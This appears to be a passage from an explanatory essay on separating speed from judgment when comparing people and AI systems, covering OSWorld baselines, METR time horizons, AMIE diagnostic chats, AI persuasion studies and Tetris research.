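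Whether that is unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model and its tools choose better than unaided people, the computation is fairly counted as part of the model's performance. If the claim is about judgment under equal conditions, people need at least paper, an undo button with no penalty and a copy of the puzzle to experiment on. The evaluator should also run the model with several compute budgets. Astra's results with the adapter hardly depended on its reasoning setting, ranging from 96.7% with reasoning turned off to 99.9% at the best setting, so its lead did not come from long deliberation on each move. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and a claim based on those results would have to name the setting.

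## Comparing people and AI on computer and software tasks

Evaluators can pause a puzzle game while the player thinks, but in office work and programming, using the software is part of the task. The best-known test of everyday computer use is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. An AI agent receives images of the screen and sends mouse and keyboard commands. *cua-speedrun* lists four recent models with scores between 78.7% and 86.1% on the current version, compared with a human reference of 72.4%. Claims that agents are "above human" at using computers often rely on that human score alone, so it matters who was tested and how they worked.

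### The people behind OSWorld's human score

The figure comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The participants were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The researchers recorded how long each task took but mention no time limit. The median time was 112 seconds, and a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more.

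The students' success rates for each application correspond to whole numbers of tasks, totaling 267 out of 369, so the human score seems to be based on one attempt per task. Its margin of error would then be about 5 percentage points, even if the students were typical of the people the claim is about.

| Time people took | Share of tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 28.7% | 84.9% |
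| 1 to 3 minutes | 40.1% | 81.1% |
| More than 3 minutes | 30.2% | 49.6% |

More than half of the failures were on tasks in the last row. This does not show that the students needed more time, because the tasks were sorted into rows by how long the students took. A student who spent ten minutes looking for the right menu in an image editor and then gave up would have put an easy task in the last row.

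Xie and colleagues say that people often made careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and editing many cells. People also struggled with tasks that require typed commands, such as recording the computer's activity for 30 seconds. But the researchers did not count how often each kind of error occurred. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, suspects that ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks all contributed. It found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the answer key contained the wrong number, so anyone who calculated correctly would fail.

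The tasks have also changed since the students did them. In July 2025 the benchmark's developers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with new instructions for most tasks, and have since revised about another 10%. If the corrections made the tasks clearer or fairer, the same students would score higher on the current version, and 72.4% is too low a baseline for current models.

Agents can also avoid much of the pointing and clicking. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in a further 30%, commands and short scripts can replace much of the clicking. To fill every blank cell with the value above it, an agent can write a few lines of Python, while a student might copy the cells by hand. Choosing the script is a good decision, but researchers comparing judgment should tell the human participants that they may use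 one too.

These scores are evidence that current agents do better than computer science students did on their first attempt with unfamiliar software. This is useful to anyone who wants help with a program they have never used. We can infer little from them about how agents compare with experienced users, who would know where the menus are.

### GPT-6 Astra's score on 50 tasks

In September 2026, *cua-speedrun* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% on OSWorld and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs on the same 50 tasks. The human score of 72.4% is for all 369 OSWorld tasks, so the 18-point difference is not a comparison of people and the agent on the same tasks.

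The researchers chose the 50 tasks from a pool of 295 so that AI agents would get similar scores, and rank in a similar order, on the small set and the full one. They used only AI agents' results to choose the tasks, so the small set could be easier or harder for people than the full one. On 50 tasks drawn at random from the 369, the students' score would usually fall between about 61% and 84%. Astra's score is above that range, so Astra is probably ahead of the students, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

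The scoring also differs, since the human figure counts correctly completed tasks and Astra's includes partial credit. This probably makes little difference here, because the best agents' scores are mostly 87.6%, 89.6% or 91.6%, and each two-point step equals exactly one task out of 50.

Astra averaged 89.5 seconds, less than the students' median of 112, and the students' average must have been well above their median because some tasks took them so long. So the fastest agents seem to be at least as quick as beginners on short tasks. Practised users might still be faster, and the simplest way to find out would be to have them do the same 50 tasks on the same version.

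### Where an agent's time goes

Agents were much slower a year earlier. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, describe one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that a person with basic skills would need less than 30 seconds. They timed two leading agents of 2025 and found that calls to large models for planning and for checking the work took up 87% of one agent's time and 97% of the other's. Mouse and keyboard actions took less than 2% in both cases, so speeding them up would have made no noticeable difference.

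Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each OSWorld task and compared this with records of 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This minimum assumes a person who knows the software and makes no mistakes. Xie's students had to find their way around each program and must have taken extra steps too, so the difference between the agents and the students would be smaller.

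*cua-speedrun* splits the time for each task into two parts:

task time = agent time + environment time

The clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. Environment time is the time the computer takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, including any pauses the agent requests. Agent time is the rest, mostly spent waiting for the model to respond.

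Agent time includes reading the screen, working out where to click, and delays at the company that runs the model, as well as thinking. Environment time is mostly a deliberate wait, not the machine's equivalent of moving a mouse. Standard test software pauses for two seconds after each action so that menus have time to open. Astra sent an average of 5.9 batches of actions per task, so these pauses would account for about 12 of the 12.7 seconds of environment time the researchers measured, not counting pauses the agent requested.

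They then built a faster connection that cut those 12.7 seconds to 0.3. Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99, although subtracting the time saved would give about 77. Screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished responding, so the agent opened a "Save As" window, did not see it, and asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The number of batches rose from 5.9 to 8.2, while the score stayed about the same. Estimates of how fast people would be without a keyboard and mouse also assume that nothing else changes, which this experiment gives a reason to doubt.

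More reasoning can make an agent faster. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same 50 tasks with different amounts of reasoning.

| Per task | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Tokens generated | 1,598 | 4,125 |
| Calls to the model | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Time | 492 s | 268 s |

Dividing time by calls gives 8.8 seconds per call at the low setting and 8.2 at the medium one, so almost all the time saved at the medium setting came from making fewer calls. At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. Its long task time was a sign of poor decisions, which no adjustment for typing or network speed would reveal.

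In other cases, the time changed but the decisions apparently did not. When the researchers limited Astra to one action per response at its highest reasoning setting, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and its score stayed at 91.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long with medium reasoning as with low and got the same score. To find out why one agent is slower than another, an evaluator should therefore compare the number of steps, the time per step and the score, and then review recordings of the steps that went wrong.

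### Tasks that are quick for people

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts from email and a bank account. Two annotators timed each task to estimate how long a skilled person would take, and the median is about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Tasks that take people longer were usually harder for the agents. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, meaning that five models scored below 30% on average. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were also hard and only 11.1% were easy. The percentages fit a split of the 108 tasks into 9 quick, 61 medium and 38 long ones, in which case only four quick tasks were hard. The average also includes weaker models, so a quick task could count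 as hard even if the best agent did fairly well.

The examples are more informative than the percentages, because a failed task lowers the score in the same way whether the agent was too slow or showed poor judgment. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a travel website. A person closes it easily, but the agents clicked where the close button had been in their screenshot. They had understood the page, and pausing the website while they thought would have solved the problem. In another task, a new chat message changed the rules for approving purchases while the agent was working, and the agent kept following the old rules. A pause would not have helped, because the agent had the information and did not use it, which is evidence of poor judgment.

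Newer agents do much better. On 52 of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at its high reasoning setting and took about 15 minutes per task, according to *cua-speedrun*. This score includes partial credit, so it should be compared with the 54.8% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored with partial credit on all 108 tasks, not with 20.6%. Fifteen minutes is far less than the 1.6 hours a skilled person would need, but the human times are for finishing the task, and an agent averaging 75% leaves some of the work undone or wrong.

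### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The most widely quoted comparison in software uses people's time to measure how difficult a task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people and AI models attempt the same tasks and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a software engineer about five hours, regardless of how long the model itself worked.

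To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1 and the horizon is five hours, the model would succeed on 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

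In its original 2025 study, METR hired skilled people and paid them extra for speed or success. They had up to eight hours, and METR measured the time for a task as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The models had no time limit, so their speed did not affect their scores, unlike in the live games, where slow responses ruined a model's score. Human speed still matters, because anything that slows people down makes the task count as harder.

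The human time includes reading the instructions and existing code, typing, waiting for programs and tests to run, and learning how an unfamiliar project works, as well as solving the problem. Learning the project can add a lot of time. In the 2025 study, contractors new to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take a maintainer less than two and a half. The ratio is probably smaller for most of METR's tasks, which are more self-contained, but the human baseline can depend heavily on whose time is measured.

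Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that, in the middle range, people spend the additional minutes on reading, looking things up and typing, which add little difficulty for a model. Fithian does not test this, and the choice of tasks could also be responsible.

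### When typing changes a time horizon

Studies of programmers' computer activity suggest that they spend little of their time typing code. In 2018 Xin Xia, Lingfeng Bao and colleagues published a study of 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of their time understanding programs, 24% navigating code and other material, 5% editing and 13% on other things. In 2015 Roberto Minelli, Andrea Mocci and Michele Lanza analysed about 200 hours of work by 18 developers and also found that editing took about 5% of their time.

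Both studies inferred what developers were doing from their actions on the computer, so the boundaries are rough. Someone who stops to think in the middle of a line may still count as editing. Developers at work also know their projects better than METR's participants did, so they might spend a larger share of their time typing. Even so, 5% is a reasonable first estimate for programming. It is lower than the share of about 20% estimated from standard operator times for the spreadsheet example and for the terminal tasks of Hu and colleagues.

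If typing takes up the same share s of the human time on every task, removing it multiplies each task's human time, and therefore the horizon, by 1 − s. The next table applies this to a model with a horizon of 12 hours and to one that can only do very short tasks.

| What people no longer have to do | Share of time | Horizon before | Horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | 5% | 12 hours | 11.4 hours |
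| Edit code and navigate | 29% | 12 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Type, in short tasks that are half typing | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the first change, a 5% reduction, equals only about eight days of progress. Removing all navigation as well would equal less than two months, and it would remove too much, because deciding which file to open is part of a programmer's judgment.

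Typing matters more to the trend when its share differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the best model's horizon grows from 2 minutes to 4 hours in four years. That is a 120-fold increase, or one doubling every 6.9 months. If typing takes up half of the 2 minutes but only 5% of the 4 hours, removing it leaves horizons of 1 minute and 3.8 hours. The increase becomes 228-fold, and the doubling time falls to 6.1 months. Progress looks faster because the earlier model's tasks were even easier than their completion times suggested.

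Short tasks hardly affect the time horizons of recent models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. With so few failures, halving the human times for those tasks would barely change its time horizon.

The long tasks are a much larger source of uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR, says that there are few of them and that their human times are more often guessed than measured. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 0.6-hour adjustment for editing is tiny compared with that range. Timing more people on long tasks would improve the horizon estimate far more than measuring how fast they type.

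### Results at different time budgets

Horizon measurements don't limit the model's time, so they can't show whether people or AI do better when both have the same amount. METR tested this in 2024 with RE-Bench, which consists of seven machine learning research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Both sides could divide their total time among several attempts and keep the best result.

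| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agent scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Many experts had produced little after two hours because they were still reading the code and setting up their first experiments, but the experts gained more from additional time than the agents did. Instant typing would have helped the experts a little at two hours, but they would still have had to understand the problem.

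These results are out of date because the agents used models from 2024. People also gained more than agents from extra time in the 2026 programming contests in *When Agents Slow Down*, but that does not show whether people or agents would lead on RE-Bench's problems today.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest comparison, appeared on November 20. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The comparison also includes research tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at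 scoring philosophical arguments.

Unlike RE-Bench, the new tasks compare performance across kinds of work instead of time budgets. They come closer to isolating judgment because designing a useful test and weighing an argument take little typing and no quick reactions, so a model's speed gives it no obvious advantage or handicap. But the standard is other people's opinion, in one case that of METR's own staff, and two tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim about judgment. The result is consistent with a model that is very good at work it can check as it goes and weaker at deciding what is worth doing.

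## Comparing experts with AI through typed answers

Written expert work under a time limit can test typing speed as well as judgment, even when it requires no quick reactions, because a person can type only so much in the time allowed. Suppose a doctor has 20 minutes to chat with a patient online and spends half of it waiting for the patient's messages and reading them. At 40 words a minute, she can write at most 400 words in the other ten minutes, and fewer if she stops to think. If she needs 250 words to explain her diagnosis and advice, she has 150 left, enough for ten questions of 15 words each. Speaking at 150 words a minute, she could say 1,500 words in the same ten minutes.

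A program that writes almost instantly has no such limit. The doctor may get less information from the patient than the program does, which could make her diagnosis worse. Even if her diagnosis is right, graders may find her answers lacking in detail.

### AMIE and doctors in a text chat

AMIE is an AI system from Google that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and had two text chats for each, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024), gives a limit of 20 minutes per chat. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each listed three to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first,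 and recommended tests and treatment. Specialists then graded the chats and the recommendations.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26. The measures covered diagnosis, treatment plans, empathy and clarity of explanation. But Tu and colleagues caution that doctors are not used to consulting by live text chat, so the study does not represent their usual practice. The doctors had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated online consultations. Peter Szolovits, a reviewer for the journal, also noted in the *Peer Review File* that remote consultations typically use speech, and video that lets patients show a rash or a stiff joint.

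### Which results depend on length

Empathy ratings are among the measures that typing speed can affect most. AMIE's replies were significantly longer and more structured than the doctors'. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made AMIE seem to have spent more time on each reply, and patients tend to be more satisfied when doctors spend more time with them. Ratings of completeness have the same problem, because a doctor who runs out of time leaves things out.

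The list of diagnoses is less affected by typing speed, since the doctors wrote it after the chat. But AMIE always listed ten diagnoses and the doctors listed 5.36 on average, so AMIE had nearly twice as many chances to include the right one. Comparing only the first diagnosis on each list removes this advantage, and AMIE was still significantly more accurate.

The researchers also tested whether AMIE did better because it had obtained more information. They had AMIE diagnose the patients from transcripts of the doctors' chats. It was about as accurate as with its own chats, and more accurate than the doctors who had conducted the interviews. Patients had also written about as many words to the doctors as to AMIE. So the doctors had asked good enough questions, despite having to type them, but AMIE apparently drew better conclusions from the answers.

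This is the best evidence in the study that AMIE's advantage involved judgment. However, another AI model graded the diagnoses in this comparison, and the doctors had to think about the case while typing. Asking other doctors to diagnose the same patients from the finished transcripts would show whether typing had distracted the first group.

Length may also affect how treatment plans are scored. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE and 21 doctors managed simulated patients over several visits. Google reports that AMIE matched the doctors in overall management reasoning and that its plans scored significantly higher for precision and for following guidelines. A precise plan usually takes more words than a vague one, so the result for overall reasoning is probably the better measure of judgment.

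### When doctors can speak

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that could also interpret images, but its 19 doctors still had to type. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let doctors talk. In a pilot with 20 scenarios, both AMIE and the doctors consulted by text, by voice alone and by video. An AI model graded each consultation and the written recommendations against a checklist for that scenario. The table gives the percentage of points earned by text and by voice.

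| Part of the checklist | Doctors: text / voice | AMIE: text / voice | AMIE's lead: text / voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 57.5 / 77.5 | 78.3 / 78.3 | 20.8 / 0.8 |
| Perception and examination | 26.2 / 37.9 | 42.5 / 52.1 | 16.3 / 14.2 |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0 / 80.0 | 92.5 / 90.0 | 17.5 / 10.0 |
| Treatment plan | 53.8 / 63.7 | 61.3 / 61.3 | 7.5 / −2.4 |
| Communication | 72.5 / 70.0 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 22.5 / 25.0 |
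| **Overall** | **55.6 / 66.7** | **72.4 / 73.7** | **16.8 / 7.0** |

Speaking instead of typing raised the doctors' overall score by 11 points and AMIE's by about one, which cut AMIE's lead by more than half. Its lead in history taking almost disappeared, while its lead in reasoning and diagnosis shrank less, to 21 points when both sides used video. Typing therefore seems to have reduced the doctors' questions more than their correct diagnoses. The scores for individual skills are imprecise because there were only 20 scenarios. For example, the doctors' score for typed history taking has a 95% interval from 49% to 68%.

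The main study used 100 new scenarios, and experienced primary care doctors did the grading. Ten doctors consulted by video, with their own cameras off because AMIE had no face. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and the doctors' first three in 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about nine minutes with both AMIE and the doctors. AMIE therefore kept its advantage in diagnosis when consultations moved from typing to speech.

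AMIE's advantage in empathy was less robust. The graders still rated it as more empathetic, but the patient actors no longer saw a significant difference and leaned towards the doctors for building rapport. The actors might have preferred the doctors more clearly if they could have seen them.

This study still relied partly on writing. After each call, the doctors filled in a questionnaire about their diagnosis and plan, while AMIE wrote several drafts of its answers and combined the drafts. The graders saw both sets of answers, so a doctor who wrote briefly could lose points for treatment planning.

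A smaller study of spoken consultations had the opposite result. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested another Google system, AI co-clinician, by video in 20 scenarios. Doctors did as well or better on every general measure, and scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses compared with the system's 73%. But only three doctors took part, and the people who played the patients also did the grading and knew when they were talking to a doctor. The system may also have been at a disadvantage in speed, because a delay that hardly matters in a text chat is very noticeable in a spoken conversation. When Nagda and colleagues ran its design in simulated conversations, it took 21 seconds on average to reply, while their own design took less than three.

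There is still little evidence from ordinary practice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took typed histories from real patients before urgent care appointments, and the researchers never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. The study mainly tested whether such a service is safe and workable. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the health company Included Health that could provide stronger evidence, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

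### Scoring written reasoning

Researchers can also skip the conversation and ask doctors to write out their reasoning about a case. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared physicians with a language model partly in this way. They scored the answers with R-IDEA, which gives up to four points for a summary of the case and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and considering alternatives.

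All ten points depend on what someone writes down. A doctor who writes only "probably a clot in the lung, scan now" may have considered three alternatives and made the right decision, but she would earn few points. Doctors often leave out what a colleague would take for granted, while a language model can spell everything out in very little time. The model could therefore score higher partly because its notes are fuller.

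*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports both R-IDEA scores and diagnostic accuracy for 17 AI models, which allows a partial check. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in the scores account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 8.90 out of 10 for its reasoning, above the average of 8.22, but its diagnostic accuracy was below the median. R-IDEA seems to measure something related to good decisions, at least among AI models, but it is too loosely related to accuracy to replace checking the decisions themselves.

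### Persuasion at human speed

Output speed may matter even more when the aim is to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI models argue for British policy positions in text chats and measured how far each chat moved the other person's opinion on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and were paid to research them. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, which is 34 words a minute including thinking time. The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

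The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI's lead over these debaters was 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, the lead fell to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of people and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims.

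So the AI needed its extra output to beat the coached debaters. It is less clear that typing speed held the debaters back. Someone who could type instantly might still not know enough to recall 37 relevant facts in a quarter of an hour. But the chat software did make people slower than they might normally be, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. Letting debaters dictate, or paste from their own notes, would help separate the effects of typing speed and knowledge.

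The limits also did not equalize total output. The slowed AI averaged 6.4 messages per conversation, or about 350 words, and the coached debaters averaged 4.7, or about 280 words. With equal totals, the debaters might have slightly outperformed the AI.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that the AI's messages were substantially longer and more complex than those of paid human persuaders, so its comparison is open to the same doubt.

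### Reducing the effect of typing

Dictation is the simplest remedy, because it leaves the task unchanged and most people speak much faster than they type. The evaluator should stop the clock while people correct transcription errors, and give them time to practise, since composing a structured answer aloud is a separate skill.

Equal word limits make it harder for graders to reward length. The limit should be generous enough that people can reach it in the time available, or it will bind only the AI. Language models also don't follow word limits reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by changing the requested length every day:

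next target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

If the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This method equalises only the average, so some messages will still be much longer than others. For written answers to a fixed set of questions, an evaluator can reject any answer that exceeds the limit.

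Structured answers reduce the amount of writing further. A form could ask for the next test, how urgently the patient needs care, and exactly three diagnoses in order, so that nobody gains by listing ten. The drawback is that the form prompts both doctors and the AI to consider things they might otherwise have missed, such as urgency.

Finally, the evaluator can score only the decision, such as the first diagnosis or whether to send the patient to hospital. This removes nearly all the benefit of writing more, but a lucky guess then counts as much as a well-reasoned answer, so the test needs more cases. Scoring only the decision also leaves out explanation, which is part of a doctor's job. A sensible compromise is to score the decision first and report the grade for the written explanation separately.

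None of these remedies helps if the doctor failed to ask an important question because she had to type. To remove that effect, the evaluator has to let her interview the patient by voice, or give her and the AI the same finished transcript.

### When typing belongs in the test

It is reasonable to test a service by text chat if it will operate that way. Tu and colleagues chose chat because it is the most common way people use language models, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns already send billions of text messages. Slow typing is one of the working conditions of such a service, so it should stay in the comparison.

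The human baseline should then come from people who already work by text chat. Doctors who answer patients by chat every day probably type faster than those who had two practice sessions, and they may have standard paragraphs ready to paste. Patients matter too because they also have to type. In simulations, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE diagnosed less accurately when patients had poor English, a problem trained actors are unlikely to reveal.

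If a health service is choosing between an AI chat and a doctor on a video call, each side should use its own medium in the comparison. In the main study by Nagda and colleagues, AMIE earned 75% of the checklist points by text chat, and the doctors earned 68% by video on the same 100 scenarios.

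## Testing the separation and reporting the result

Dictation, reaction delays and pauses help an evaluator compare judgment only if people's decisions stay much the same when the evaluator changes how fast they can act. Their decisions often change, because people choose plans that their hands can carry out and sometimes use their hands to help them think. An evaluator should therefore check whether speed and judgment can be separated on a task before reporting how much each contributes to the score.

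### Moving a piece to think about it

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the key presses of Tetris players. A piece with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average if its starting and final orientations are random and the player can turn it only one way. Players turned such pieces more than that. They sometimes began within 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece was visible and well before they could have decided where to put it.

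Kirsh and Maglio call an action "epistemic" if its main purpose is to make thinking easier, and "pragmatic" if it brings the player closer to the goal. Turning a piece with a key takes as little as 100 milliseconds, and they estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200. Turning the piece and looking at it may therefore be the quickest way to find out whether it fits. But the estimate comes from a pilot experiment with three players. It also seems to include the time they needed to recognise two shapes and press a button, so imagining the turn probably takes less time.

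Two other habits are hard to explain as clumsiness. When only the bottom of a new piece was showing, players were more likely to turn it if that part could belong to several pieces. Turning it revealed the full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. They did this mostly before long drops, when it is harder to judge by eye where a piece will land.

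Subtracting the time for such key presses from a human score would be a mistake. Suppose an extra turn takes 0.25 seconds and saves the player 0.6 seconds of thought. An evaluator who subtracts the time for the turn would predict that the player could be 0.25 seconds faster per piece without it, when she would actually be 0.35 seconds slower.

Kirsh and Maglio thought good players relied on these moves. *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) tested this on 173 games by 59 players, most of them from tournament qualifying rounds. A log of key presses doesn't show a player's intentions, so the study used five criteria of varying strictness to identify the moves. The most lenient counted any piece that a player moved both left and right. The strictest counted only pieces that went to a wall and then back by no more than three squares.

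By the lenient criterion, such moves became more common as beginners improved and then much rarer among strong players. No player who scored over 100,000 points used the wall in this way for more than 2% of pieces. In one game of more than a million points, the player turned only one of 1,281 pieces through more than its full set of orientations. The criteria also count slips and changes of mind, such as when a player heads right and then notices a better place on the left. This overcounting makes the low figures for experts more convincing, but the rise among beginners may only mean that they changed their plans more often.

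The two studies may both be right, because Destefano and colleagues estimate that Kirsh and Maglio's players were far below tournament standard even after 20 hours of practice. Taking the controls away is therefore probably safer with experts than with ordinary players, who supply many human baselines. Destefano and colleagues also left out the early turns that reveal a hidden piece, because their version showed each piece in full. They regard those turns as a way of gathering information rather than a substitute for thinking. The distinction hardly matters for a human baseline, since a player without controls can't make either kind of turn.

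### Skills that improve together

Even when experts do not need their hands to think, their speed and judgment may be hard to separate in the data. *Distinguishing experts from novices by the Mind's Hand and Mind's Eye* (2018), by John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray, describes 240 people who each played Tetris for an hour. The researchers measured 39 features of every placement, such as the time to the first key press and the height of the pile. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of features that vary together. Each of the three main components combined perception, decision-making and action.

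*The Building Blocks of Expertise* (Lindstedt, 2017) analyzes the same players in more detail, using four components. Two mostly describe the pile, which results from earlier choices and slips. A component called "decide-move-placed" combines short reaction times, few unnecessary key presses and a good fit between the piece and the pile. It was the only component that significantly predicted skill among the 27 players who completed level 9, where a piece falls in two seconds.

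The same component distinguished these 27 players from one another at level 1, where a piece takes more than 14 seconds to fall and nobody has to hurry. Lindstedt suggests that the best players were "quick but not rushed". Using only level 1 play, a model based on all four components predicted the winner in 20 of 24 tournament matches, whereas the players' qualifying scores predicted 14. An evaluator who treated quick play as only hand speed would have discarded some of the best evidence of skill.

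Speed and judgment may still be separate abilities even though they increase together, as children's height and vocabulary do. The analysis also compared individual placements, so some of the correlation could come from easy pieces, which lead to a quick decision, few key presses and a good fit whoever is playing. But recordings of normal play are not enough to separate the two abilities, because they never include good judgment with slow hands or poor judgment with fast ones, so the evaluator has to create those combinations.

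### Plans that suit the hands

People also adapt their decisions to what they can carry out. A Tetris piece can need three presses to reach the right orientation with one rotation button, but never more than two if the player also has a button that turns it the other way. Lindstedt found that ten regional champions mostly turned pieces in one direction, while ten leading players at the world championship used both buttons. Lindstedt and Gray, in *The "cognitive speed-bump"*, report that using both buttons briefly delays the world championship players at the start of each piece, because they have to decide which way to turn it, even when the direction makes no difference. They accept the delay because they save more time on key presses.

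A player whose pieces turned instantly would have no reason to learn this method and might also take different risks. In Lindstedt's data, even the best of the 240 players cleared four rows at once, which earns the most points, much less often as the pieces sped up. Players at the world championship kept doing it at speeds the others never reached. Whether clearing single rows is sensible or timid can therefore depend on the player.

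People may show different judgment when a machine carries out their actions than when they use their own hands. AI systems adapt too, as AlphaStar did when it trained under different action limits. Any test that separates speed from judgment has to allow for this adaptation.

### Crossing who decides with who acts

A crossed comparison measures all four combinations of human or machine decisions with human or machine execution. Researchers then don't have to assume that speed and judgment contribute independently, and the results can show if they don't.

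Suppose a new railway simulator scores each session from 0 to 100. The program receives each train's destination 0.8 seconds after the train appears, about when a dispatcher would have read it, so that faster reading gives it no advantage. In one condition its commands take effect at once, and in another they take as long as a dispatcher needs to move the pointer and click. These are the invented results:

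| Who chooses the track | Human execution | Machine execution |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 50 | 70 |
| Program | 55 | 90 |

The program with machine execution leads the dispatchers with human execution by 40 points. There are two ways to get from 50 to 90:

- Change the judgment first, then the execution: 50 → 55 → 90. Judgment accounts for 5 points and speed for 35.
- Change the execution first, then the judgment: 50 → 70 → 90. Speed accounts for 20 points and judgment for 20.

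Both calculations are correct. They differ because of the interaction, which is the part of the gap that appears only when judgment and execution both change:

interaction = 90 − 70 − 55 + 50 = 15 points

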